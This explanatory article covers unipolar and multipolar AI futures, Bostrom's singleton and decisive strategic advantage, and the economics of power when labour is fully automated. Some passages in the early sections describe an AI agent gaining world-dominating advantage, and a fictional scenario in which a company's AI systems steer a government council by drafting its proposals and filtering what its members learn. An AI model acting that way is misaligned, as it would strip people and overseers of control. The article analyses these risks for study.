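# Unipolar and multipolar outcomes from AI, and whether markets still spread power under full automation

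## What unipolar, multipolar and distributed power mean

People who study the long-run effects of AI often sort possible futures by how many centres of power they contain. In a unipolar outcome, a single actor (an AI system, a company, a state or a small group of people) can make the decisions that shape the future, and no one can overrule it. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold comparable power, and none can overrule all the others. The terms come from international relations, where a "pole" is a great power.

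The world is multipolar now, and part of the reason is economic. Governments and companies need work, money and business from large numbers of people, who can often take them elsewhere. AI might end some of these needs. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far that could go, whether markets would still spread power if machines could do all the work, and whether one dominant actor would be better or worse than several.

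### One centre of power or several

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

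In other ways the concept is loose. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also contain a huge variety of people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and they could vote on what it does. It could be a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that enforces a few background rules and is otherwise almost invisible. Bostrom even includes cases with no ruler. If every advanced culture accepted the same fundamental values, he would count those cultures and their shared values together as one "agency". The same goes for a moral code that tells its followers to favour each other, once so many have joined that people no longer benefit from staying out. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

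"Singleton" is broad enough that its meaning differs slightly from that of "unipolar outcome". A world that had converged on one moral code would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if no one in it could impose a decision on the rest. Writers on AI usually imagine a unipolar outcome as having an identifiable actor at the top. Both terms fit most of the cases that people argue about.

Bostrom also proposed the singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought it more likely true than not, but called it an open question. His historical argument is that political organization has grown in scale from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies. That is only a few steps to extrapolate from, and international bodies have produced nothing like a world authority. He also named technologies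 that might affect the outcome, such as better surveillance, which could help a singleton form, and wider use of cryptography, which could hinder it.

His 2014 book *Superintelligence* explicitly defined another term, decisive strategic advantage, as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder might use that lead to build a singleton but could decline to, and a singleton could also come about by agreement without anyone ever having had such a lead. A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, titled *Decisive strategic advantage*, adds two qualifications. The term is relative to circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might be far too little today. Domination can also require much more than destruction does, since two nuclear-armed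 states may each be able to ruin the other without either being able to give it orders.

Multipolar outcomes tend to be defined by what does not happen. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, call a scenario multipolar when no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that standard, a world in which one power is five times as strong as its nearest rival but cannot subdue it is multipolar. A definition that required comparable power would place that world somewhere between unipolar and multipolar. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes a single AI agent with a decisive strategic advantage from a stable spread of power among many AI agents. Companies or states that own AI systems raise the same problem, and they get most of the attention in arguments about markets.

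A description of a multipolar outcome should also say when it holds, because the outcome may not last. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), an amateur summary of the book's chapter on multipolar outcomes, describes two ways a singleton could still form after several superintelligent systems exist. A further technological leap could give one of them a decisive advantage, or the powers could unite by treaty.

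### Whether the public holds any of the power

How many actors hold power at the top is a separate question from whether ordinary people hold any. Discussions often conflate the two, as if several rival powers meant a free public and one power meant tyranny. Economic power is distributed when many separate people and organisations can refuse, replace or outbid one another. For example, a nurse can resign, a shopper can change shops, and a lender can turn down a loan. Economic power can be more or less distributed in either a unipolar or a multipolar world, which gives four combinations.

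| | The public holds some of the power | The public holds almost none |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant actor** | A democratic world republic | A world dictatorship, or one company whose AI systems steer the government |
| **Several comparable actors** | Rival states and firms that need workers, customers and voters | Rival owners of AI whose machines do all the work |

Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a subtler version of the dictatorship in a fictional story. An American AI company, Apex, automates AI research in 2029 and wins three of the nine seats on a government council that directs all AI development in the country. By 2032 the president still holds office, but when he or she proposes to block Apex's merger with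 a rival, economic models predict collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could dictate terms to other nations, but they don't need to, because their AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and determine what information its members receive. The story doesn't show how likely this outcome is, but it does show why the survival of a president or a council is poor evidence that the public still has a say.

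The easiest combination to overlook is several rival AI owners and a powerless public, because the rivals check one another, which looks safe. Suppose five companies, or five states, each own AI systems and robots that do all their work and fighting. No one of them could overrule the other four, but they also wouldn't need any workers or recruits, so a general strike would stop nothing. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about strikes and uprisings where all economic and military activity is automated.

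Medieval Europe is a partial precedent. Its hundreds of lords and princes kept each other in check, while most peasants had no voice in government. But lords needed peasants to work the land, so peasants could withhold their labour. Owners of fully automated estates would not have that reason to bargain. Rivalry between states might undermine the worst regimes, but 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI could let states make permanently binding commitments, and that a state could then use threats to force others to recognise its regime for ever. This is speculative, because no one has shown that AI could make such commitments unbreakable. If it cannot, rivalry might still give the public an occasional opening.

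Today's world fits the case of rival states and firms that need their people, though not equally well everywhere. 80,000 Hours counts over two billion people living in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. Many of the six billion can still change employers, move their savings or start a business, which gives them real but limited power.

Power is also different from material comfort. 80,000 Hours grants that AI might make most people far better off than the richest are now, if the powerful chose to allow it, while leaving them with no political influence. These people would be well off, but the powerful could take their wealth away and they would have nothing to bargain with.

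### The economic terms

In economics, "market power" is a firm's ability to hold its price above its cost. This is nearly the reverse of power spread through markets, which is the power customers have when they can choose among many sellers. A bakery in a town with ten bakeries has almost no market power, because its customers will go to another if it charges too much. If the other nine close, it has plenty, because its customers can no longer easily go elsewhere. Economists therefore read market power as a sign of concentration.

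Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To compute it, take each firm's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add the squares:

- Four firms with 25% each: 4 × 25² = 2,500.
- One firm with 70% and three with 10% each: 70² + 3 × 10² = 4,900 + 300 = 5,200.

Both markets have four firms, so counting firms doesn't distinguish them. Squaring the shares does, because it gives large shares extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of *n* equal firms scores 10,000/*n*, so dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the equivalent number of equal firms. For the lopsided market that number is about 1.9, which makes it slightly more concentrated than a market split equally between two firms. The index also equals 10,000/*n* plus the sum of the squared gaps between each firm's share and the average share. In the lopsided market, the leader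 is 45 points above the average and the other three firms are each 15 points below it, so the gaps add 45² + 3 × 15² = 2,700 to the minimum score of 2,500 for four firms.

The index measures only the sellers in one market at a time, so it misses some things that matter a good deal for AI. Suppose the four equal firms all rent their AI from one AI supplier, a company that builds the most capable models and sells access to them. Their market still scores 2,500, although the supplier could cut off all four. The score would also stay at 2,500 if all four firms dismissed all their employees.

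The labour share is a more useful measure of that loss. It is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and land. If a bakery has $100,000 left after paying for flour and power, and spends $60,000 of it on wages, its labour share is 60%. 80,000 Hours estimates that around half of the world's gross domestic product (GDP, the total value that economies produce) goes to human labour, roughly $50 trillion a year. These figures are rounded, since $50 trillion is nearer 45% of the $110 trillion it gives for world GDP. The labour share matters for power because nearly every adult has some ability to work, while far fewer own much capital.

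Full automation is a state in which AI and robots can do every economically useful task at lower cost than people. People could still have jobs in that state, because laws, habit or a taste for human company could keep them employed long after machines could do the work more cheaply. Forecasts can depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of researchers with papers at leading AI venues, cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116, with about a 20% chance before 2050. Slow adoption might explain some of the 69-year gap, but its size also suggests that the respondents had no settled view. AI has advanced so much since the survey that neither year deserves much weight.

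### How concentrated the world is now

80,000 Hours describes the starting point as one where no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Newer statistics support the claim about companies but show one country slightly above a quarter.

The United States produces slightly more than a quarter of world GDP. The world total in 2025 was $118.35 trillion, according to World Bank data republished in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), and the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has almost the same figure. Trading Economics (2026) reports a World Bank figure of $30.77 trillion for the United States, or 26.0% of the total. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the IMF's October forecasts for this year, has the United States at $32.64 trillion out of a little over $128 trillion,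 or about 25.5%, and China at $21.55 trillion, or about 17%.

These sums convert currencies at market exchange rates. Economists also compare countries at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same prices everywhere, so a haircut counts equally whether it is cheap or expensive locally. On that basis the order reverses, and the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output in 2025 and the United States 14.6%. Market rates are probably the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as advanced chips, and purchasing power parity is probably the better guide to what it can build or whom it can feed at home.

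Treating countries as firms in a single market and using the parity shares gives a concentration index of roughly 750. China contributes 384 points, the United States 213, India 67, and all other countries together about 100. This is about as concentrated as a world of thirteen countries with equal output. Output is only a rough stand-in for power. Russia, for example, produces 3.4% of world output but has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

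The claim about companies holds by a wider margin. 80,000 Hours used Walmart's revenue of $680 billion, about 0.6% of world GDP. Amazon has since overtaken Walmart, and Fortune (2026) puts its 2025 revenue above $700 billion, also about 0.6%. Even this overstates Amazon's share, because GDP counts only the value each firm adds to what it buys, while revenue includes the full price of a television that Amazon bought from another firm and resold.

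The 500 largest companies have a combined revenue of more than a third of world GDP, according to Fortune. Its press release for the same ranking puts the share at "two-thirds", but the release's total of $43.1 trillion is 36% of world GDP. Those companies employ 70.2 million people, and Amazon alone takes 1.5 million people to run, according to 80,000 Hours.

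## How a market economy spreads power

Amazon needs its 1.5 million workers, as well as its suppliers, customers, lenders and the lawmakers who set the rules it operates under. A market economy spreads power to the extent that groups like these can refuse to cooperate with a firm and their refusal would hurt it.

### Who can stop a carmaker

A large carmaker, for example, needs many different people. Its workers can leave individually, without organising. In 1913 so many men quit Ford's Highland Park factory, where the new assembly line had made the work monotonous, that the company hired about 52,000 people to keep a workforce of around 14,000. The following January it roughly doubled basic pay, to five dollars a day. Workers can also strike together. In the winter of 1936–37 strikers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days, and the company recognised a union it had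 refused to deal with.

Suppliers can stop a carmaker too, even little-known ones. In March 2022, Toyota shut all fourteen of its plants in Japan for a day after a cyberattack on Kojima Industries, which makes plastic parts.

Most suppliers want the business, so they rarely refuse outright, but being able to refuse gets them better terms. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, explains this with a customised machine. Many builders may compete for the order, but once one has started work, both builder and buyer lose if they part. Suppose the machine will be worth $10 million to the carmaker and the builder needs another $2 million to finish it, leaving $8 million to divide. If the deal fails, the builder can sell the unfinished machine for $3 million, and the carmaker can start again elsewhere for $9 million, a gain of $1 million. Together they would get $4 million,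 which is $4 million less than if they finish the machine. If they split that difference evenly, the builder gets 3 + 2 = $5 million and the carmaker gets 1 + 2 = $3 million.

Now suppose that another builder could do the whole job for $6 million. The carmaker's fallback rises to $4 million, so staying together earns the two only $1 million more than they could get separately. Splitting that evenly, as before, gives the carmaker $4.5 million and the builder $3.5 million. The carmaker gains $1.5 million because a rival builder is available, even though it never hires that rival. The same arithmetic applies to employment, where the employee's fallback is another job and the employer's is another worker or a machine.

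A single customer has little power over a carmaker, but customers don't need to coordinate to put pressure on it. If another company's car is better value, thousands of them will switch in the same month. It matters that new rivals can enter the market, because customers need somewhere to switch to. The video rental chain Blockbuster had a network of shops that a newcomer would have struggled to copy, but the shops stopped protecting it once people began to rent films over the internet.

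Investors can refuse to buy a firm's shares or lend to it. In theory they can also replace its managers, because they can profit by buying a badly run company cheaply and fixing it. Zingales thinks this threat has become weak in the United States, where hostile takeovers have almost disappeared and directors rarely lose their seats. A carmaker that can pay for new factories from its own profits also needs investors less.

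The state can withhold services that no one else supplies, such as courts that enforce a firm's contracts. During the Flint strike, the governor of Michigan sent the National Guard to keep order but refused to use it to evict the strikers, and his refusal did much to decide the outcome.

### Why one industry does not command the rest

A carmaker with $200 billion in revenue still depends on other firms for its steel, chips, paint, electricity and insurance. A chipmaker with hundreds of customers can make chips for less than the carmaker could, because it spreads the cost of its equipment and expertise over far more chips than one carmaker would use. Friedrich Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, which is another reason a firm that tried to run every industry would run most of them badly.

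Specialisation also makes the dependence mutual. Steelmakers could refuse to sell to carmakers, but they would all have to agree, since any one of them could profit by selling while the others held out. They would also lose some of their largest customers, and they need the trucks that vehicle makers build. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 is a fair test of what an industry can do when its members act together. The price of oil roughly quadrupled, and governments changed their foreign policies. But buyers insulated their homes and bought smaller cars, oil companies developed fields they had already found in the North Sea and Alaska, and by 1986 the price had collapsed. An industry that others depend on can have a lot of power for a decade or so, which is long enough to do damage, but substitutes tend to reduce it.

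### Theories of dispersed power

The best-known political theory built on facts like these comes from the economist Milton Friedman. His *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) argued that competitive capitalism "separates economic power from political power" and so lets one offset the other. He thought economic power was easier to disperse, because a large economy can gain another millionaire without any existing one losing money, while political power seems to have something like a fixed total, so when the central government gains power, local governments are likely to lose it. Dispersed economic power helps a dissenter who needs a printer or a meeting hall because, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) puts it, "there's always someone else to appeal to."

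Friedman claimed that capitalism was necessary for political freedom but not sufficient, since Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia both had private enterprise. The economist Gordon Tullock later objected at a conference that about 65% of Sweden's national product passed through its government, yet Swedes were as politically free as ever. Friedman conceded that economic and political freedom were less closely linked than he had believed, though he preferred the example of Hong Kong, where he thought an authoritarian government had protected economic and civil freedom better than an elected one would have. Sweden challenges his theory more than Hong Kong does, because it has political freedom without a small state. But roughly half of that 65% was transfer payments, which private individuals then spent as they liked, and most Swedish firms stayed in private hands. Sweden therefore kept its independent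 owners, who matter more to Friedman's mechanism than low taxes do.

Comparisons across countries mostly support the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis that political freedom requires economic freedom. Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, used data on up to 123 countries going back to 1970 and found few that combined high political freedom with low economic freedom. Bjørnskov (2018), in *The Hayek–Friedman Hypothesis on the Press*, found that gains in economic freedom between 1993 and 2011 tended to precede gains in press freedom. These are correlations between indices, and *Ideology and Utopia in Milton Friedman* doubts that the thesis is precise enough to prove or disprove. Every country in these samples also needed its workers, so the data cannot show whether private property would protect freedom if full automation removed that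 need.

Many American industries had only a few large firms when John Kenneth Galbraith wrote *American Capitalism* (1952). He argued that power on one side of a market encourages people on the other side to organise against it to win a share of the high profits. Steelworkers formed a union to face the steel companies, and chains such as Sears grew large enough to force down manufacturers' prices. He called this countervailing power. He also admitted that some groups, such as farm labourers, could not organise without the government's help, and that when demand was strong a union and an employer could agree on higher wages and pass the cost on to the public. The theory has a further weakness, which is that countervailing power evidently does not recover by itself after it declines. About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, and around 6% do now, although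 many industries have become more concentrated.

Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argued in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) that most societies in history have been limited access orders, in which a coalition of powerful people reserves the best opportunities for its own members. The resulting income gives those with armed followers a reason to keep the peace, since fighting would put it at risk. In an open access order, anyone who meets impersonal rules can found a company, a party or a union. Economic and political openness support each other, because new firms can finance or join an opposition, and political competition makes it hard for the government to close markets to newcomers.

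The history of the corporation fits this well. The British Crown once granted incorporation as a privilege to a favoured few, but later anyone could incorporate by registering. China fits less well, since it has let millions of private firms form over forty years without allowing an opposition party. China is still consistent with the theory if it is classed as a limited access order, where the ruling party controls the most valuable positions. But if countries are classed partly by their politics, the classification cannot prove that markets open politics.

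In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman treated dependence as the source of power. He studied Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but ending it would have hurt Bulgaria severely and Germany only slightly, so Germany could make demands. A firm likewise has power over a worker or supplier who depends on it more than it depends on them, and that power grows if the firm finds a substitute for them while they find none for the firm.

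In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation treats badly can leave, which he called exit, or complain and organise, which he called voice. *The tech brotherhood wants sovereignty* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, applies this to technology companies that control satellites, cables and data, and argues that their users have little of either. The claim is stronger for infrastructure than for most products. Someone can leave a social network with some difficulty, but an army that relies on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, may have no alternative in the middle of a war.

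### How markets also concentrate power

All four theories can also be used to argue the opposite, because the market that spreads power also produces large winners, who may use their wealth to escape the checks on them. *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* (Kenworthy, 2026) quotes the American judge Louis Brandeis, who thought a country had to choose between democracy and great concentrations of wealth.

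Zingales describes how market power and political influence can reinforce each other. A firm with market power has more means of influencing the government than its smaller competitors. For example, it can credibly promise an official a good job in five years, because people expect the firm to still exist then. It also has a stronger motive, since it fears that a government might tax or regulate its high profits away. If it uses its influence to get rules that keep rivals out, its market power grows, which gives it still more means and motive to influence the government. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that came to rule Florence.

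Zingales's strongest example is the East India Company, which received a fifteen-year trading monopoly from the English Crown in 1600. When Parliament licensed a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought into the newcomer and forced a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed the monopoly. Further lobbying and bribes helped parts of it last until 1833. By 1764 the company also effectively ruled Bengal, where it took over the grain trade and, after the drought of 1769, raised the land tax. According to Zingales, the famine that followed killed more than ten million people.

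The modern American evidence is more mixed. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its $80 billion in revenue. Zingales reads the small sum as a sign that large firms can get their way without spending much. But if both high and low spending count as evidence of influence, spending cannot test the theory, so he looks at results instead. The Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, dropped its case against Google although its staff had concluded that the company broke the law, and people from Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times in less than seven years. These facts suggest influence, but the commissioners voted unanimously and may simply have thought the case weak. A study he cites found that American regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, though those banks may also have differed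 in other ways.

Firms can have political influence without lobbying. Zingales observes that a town's main employer has political weight even if it sells in a competitive market elsewhere. Kenworthy quotes the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought officials favour business without being bribed because they know how much depends on it. This is the kind of power Hirschman described, and a fully automated firm would lose the part of it that comes from providing jobs.

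American reformers did break the circle once. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907 and strengthened antitrust law in 1914, and the New Deal broke up some of the largest financial groups. Zingales wants a state strong enough to enforce property rights but too weak to seize what it likes. An article from the American Institute for Economic Research objects that he overlooks that a government could control companies in practice while leaving them private in name. The objection is partly unfair, because he does discuss governments that demand most of the returns on an investment, but his warnings are mainly about firms that capture states.

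The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argued in *The Market Power of Technology* (2023) that innovation creates market power, which then tends to grow. In an article for Project Syndicate, he explained that many firms can survive on lower profits when they compete on price, but when they race to develop a technology, one or two win and can then stay ahead through updates, patents and acquisitions. His *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026) argues, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Private Power and the Decline Of Democracy* (2026), that such power is a permanent feature of unregulated capitalism and could destroy democracy. He told Exame's *Monopólio das big techs coloca democracia em risco* (2026) that almost every successful start-up now plans from the start to be sold. If so, the rivals expected to limit a dominant firm's power are often hoping it will buy them.

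"Permanent" is too strong, given Kurz's own evidence. Between 1895 and 1904, more than 2,000 American firms merged into 157, and he credits antitrust enforcement and the New Deal with ending that era. He replies that those trusts were illegal, which gave Theodore Roosevelt legal grounds to act against them, while today's technology firms have built their positions within the law. That is an argument for changing the law, so whether these firms keep their power depends on politics.

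### Concentration and markups before advanced AI

By most national measures, industry concentration in the United States rose for decades before AI could have been the cause. Zingales cites Grullon, Larkin and Michaely, who found that over two decades more than 75% of American industries became more concentrated and the average Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose by over 50%. The index rises by 50% when a market goes from six equal firms to four. The share of firms that were new each year also fell, from 14% in the late 1980s to under 10% in 2014.

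Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), used census data on American firms from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15% to about 30% in the average retail industry, and from about 38% to 43% in manufacturing. The labour share, meaning workers' share of income, fell most where concentration rose most, mainly because sales moved to firms that already spent little of their income on wages. For example, if two equally large firms have labour shares of 70% and 50%, the average is 60%. If the second grows to four-fifths of the market, the average drops to 54%, although neither firm's labour share has changed. The concentrating industries also had faster productivity growth, so in some of them competition may have been working well and rewarding the best firm, even as the labour share fell.

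*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) finds that the average markup of American firms, the gap between a firm's price and the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21% of that cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The average profit rate rose from 1% to 8% over the same period. The median firm's markup did not change, so the increase came from the firms with the highest markups.

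Nobody directly observes what it costs a firm to make one more unit, so they estimated the ratio of price to that cost. They multiplied a firm's sales by the percentage rise in output from 1% more variable inputs, then divided by what the firm spends on those inputs. If output rises 0.85%, a firm with $100 of sales and $70 of variable costs has a ratio of 0.85 × 100/70 = 1.21, a markup of 21%. If its variable costs fall to $53 and its sales stay the same, the markup is 60%.

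The result therefore depends on which costs count as variable. De Loecker and his colleagues used the cost of goods sold, which mostly leaves out marketing, management and software. James Traina's *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) included those expenses and found that most of the rise disappeared. In the example, if overheads grew from $20 to $35 while other costs fell from $70 to $53, total costs would barely have moved, from $90 to $88. De Loecker and his colleagues answered that overheads don't rise with each extra unit and that profits had grown by more than enough to cover them. Accounting probably can't explain the whole increase in markups, because profits rose too, but the size of the increase is still in doubt.

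National figures can also mislead about the choices people have. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) found that concentration had fallen in many local markets while it rose nationally. When a national chain opens in a town with two grocers, the country's grocery trade becomes more concentrated, but the town's shoppers gain a third shop. National concentration still matters to the chain's suppliers and the senators it lobbies, because they deal with the whole company.

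Estimates of pure profit, the income left after paying for labour and capital, have the same weakness as the markup estimates. Zingales thinks the most convincing evidence comes from Simcha Barkai, who found that pure profit rose from 2% in 1984 to 16% in 2014. Zingales gives these figures as shares of GDP, though Barkai's data cover only non-financial corporations. Kurz estimates in Project Syndicate that monopoly profits reached 31% of corporate income in the first Gilded Age (1870 to 1914, by his dating) and have reached about 25% in the second, which began in the 1980s.

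All such figures depend on an assumed cost of capital. Take a firm with $100 of income, $65 of wages and $200 of equipment. If owning equipment costs 15% a year in interest and depreciation, capital costs $30 and pure profit is $5. If interest rates fall and the rate drops to 10%, pure profit rises to $15, even though the firm's competitors haven't changed. Interest rates did fall for most of the period after 1984. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018), showed that the same method implies very high profits in the 1960s and 1970s, which few economists believe.

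Kurz also calculated that monopolies had produced about $25 trillion in stock market gains since 1980. Exame describes the $25.1 trillion as capital gains on American exchanges, which would include the gains of pension funds and ordinary savers. Keen On's *The Trouble with Trillionaires*, the notes to a podcast interview with Kurz, gives it as the gain of the top billionaires by 2019. That can't be right, because the 400 richest Americans had $6.6 trillion between them in 2025, according to Krugman's *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*.

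The largest fortunes have still grown. The 400 richest had $92 billion in 1982, and prices have risen a little more than threefold since, so their real wealth is about twenty times what it was. Krugman (2026), in *The New Inequality*, reports that wages are still falling as a share of American national income and corporate profits are rising. Market economies were therefore spreading income less widely than they once did even before advanced AI, when firms still needed nearly everyone they had needed in 1980.

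### Which dependences full automation might remove

Full automation would leave some dependences in place. Machines would still need energy, land and minerals, and the owners of those could still refuse to sell. Five others are at risk:

- Labour. Ford raised pay because it could not run the line without the men who were leaving. If a machine can do every job for less, a firm loses nothing when a worker quits or a union strikes.
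- Local knowledge. Owners rely on managers, technicians and shopkeepers who know things that head office doesn't. If AI systems can gather that knowledge and act on it, the owners may no longer need the people, or need to leave decisions to them.
- Rival suppliers. A buyer gets good terms because another builder could do the job. If every builder rents its AI from one AI supplier, or if one supplier's systems are better at everything, changing builders may achieve little.
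- Separate industries. A carmaker cannot easily make its own steel and chips because each takes years of specialised experience. If the same AI can learn every trade, a single owner might run many industries and need far fewer of the others.
- The state's need for taxpayers. Before German unification, according to Tullock, princes offered good service at low cost because a peasant could move a few miles down the road to another prince. Governments now collect much of their revenue from wages and from what wage earners buy. A government that could live on taxes from a few automated companies, or on its own machines, would have less reason to care whether its people stayed, worked or prospered.

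## Wages and ownership when machines can do all the work

Full automation would affect both hourly wages and the labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers as pay. Economists treat these separately because wages can rise while the labour share falls almost to zero.

### How the labour share can fall towards zero

Economists often describe an economy with a production function, a formula for the output Y that it can make from its capital K (machines, software and buildings) and its labour L. A common version is the constant-elasticity function:

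Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital, and ρ (rho) measures how easily machines can replace people. ρ can be at most 1, and at that value a fixed number of machines can always do the work of one person. When ρ is well below zero, extra machines are nearly useless without extra people, just as a second shovel is nearly useless to a man digging alone.

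If firms compete for workers, the wage is about what the last worker hired adds to output. Multiplying that wage by the number of workers and dividing by output gives the labour share:

labour share = (1−a)L^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]

Suppose the number of workers stays the same while machines multiply. If ρ is above zero, the term aK^ρ grows without limit and the labour share shrinks towards zero. If ρ is below zero, the term shrinks and the labour share rises towards 100%. The table shows an example of each, with a = 0.4 and L = 1.

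| Capital (K) | Output, ρ = 0.5 | Wage, ρ = 0.5 | Labour share, ρ = 0.5 | Labour share, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 21 | 2.8 | 13% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,648 | 24 | 1.5% | over 99.9% |

With ρ = 0.5, the wage rises about fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, because each worker has more equipment. Output rises more than 1,600-fold, and nearly all of the increase goes to whoever owns the machines.

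Most estimates from past data put ρ below zero. A survey by Robert Chirinko (2008) implies a value between about −1.5 and −0.7. Karabarbounis and Neiman are among those who found a positive value, about 0.2. But all these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people to run them. AI could change ρ itself, so past data are a poor guide to full automation.

At the extreme, ρ = 1 and machines are perfect substitutes for people. Suppose a robot costs $80,000, works 40,000 hours before it wears out, and needs $1 an hour of power and repairs. Ignoring interest, its work costs $3 an hour. A person who does the same job at the same speed cannot earn more than $3 an hour for long, because an employer who paid more could save money by buying a robot. Adding robots no longer makes the person more productive, so the wage stops rising with the number of machines. If robots get cheaper,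 this maximum wage falls. The prices of things that robots make would fall too, so $3 might buy more than it does now, though how much more depends on what remains scarce.

### What people could still earn

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens if computing power, or compute, is the scarce resource. He assumes that AI with enough compute will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit and that markets are competitive, so his results do not depend on any monopoly. Restrepo has sat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025.

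He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. Energy production, food and science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary if growth can continue even when the amount of it stays fixed. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples.

Restrepo proves that machines end up doing every bottleneck job, though people may do some of the same work alongside them. If only people did a bottleneck job, their fixed number would limit the rest of the economy, and the price of that work would rise until using machines was worthwhile. This weakens the common reassurance that people would specialise in whatever AI is least superior at. That reassurance rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But people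 would be like a tiny country trading with a vast one, where the vast country typically makes both goods and its costs set the prices.

Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, and if for simplicity every job is a bottleneck, output becomes a sum:

output = A × (compute + human work, measured as the compute needed to replace it)

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Workers are worth the compute they save. If an AI system would use $40 of compute an hour to do an engineer's job, the engineer earns $40 an hour, whether the economy is two or a thousand times its present size. People in supplementary jobs that machines leave alone earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise someone would replace them. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about the paper, compare this to people trading with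 ants, since even a weak trading partner can be useful to a stronger one whose time has other uses.

The labour share then cannot exceed the human fraction of that sum. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. At the higher brain estimate, ten billion people would perform 10^28, which is negligible beside 10^54. He puts present computing capacity at only 10^21 operations a second, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, it would have to grow at least 80,000-fold, unless AI can do the work with far less computation than a brain uses.

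Restrepo's result for the level of wages is more hopeful than his result for their share of income. He shows that total pay would be at least as high as before AI. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people did before, those workers would produce what they used to. If they were earning less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already allocates workers to maximize output, so they must be earning at least as much as before.

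The proof holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Farmers in the AI-free zone also need land and energy, and data centres might outbid them for both. Restrepo answers that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. But a worker who owns no land could be worse off, because wages could fall while the sum rises.

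Total pay can also rise while some workers' pay falls. If compute is the limiting factor, Restrepo expects machines to take over tasks gradually and workers to move between them. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, the change is more abrupt. If AI can do all but one of a profession's tasks, its members may earn high wages for a while because only they can do the remaining one. When AI learns that task, their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that would replace them.

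Wages could also keep rising if AI did scientific research, because better technology would make both human work and compute more productive. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year and Restrepo's measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find equals 2. Technology and wages would then both grow by 5% a year, and wages would double about every 14 years. Output would grow by 15% a year, so the labour share would still fall towards zero.

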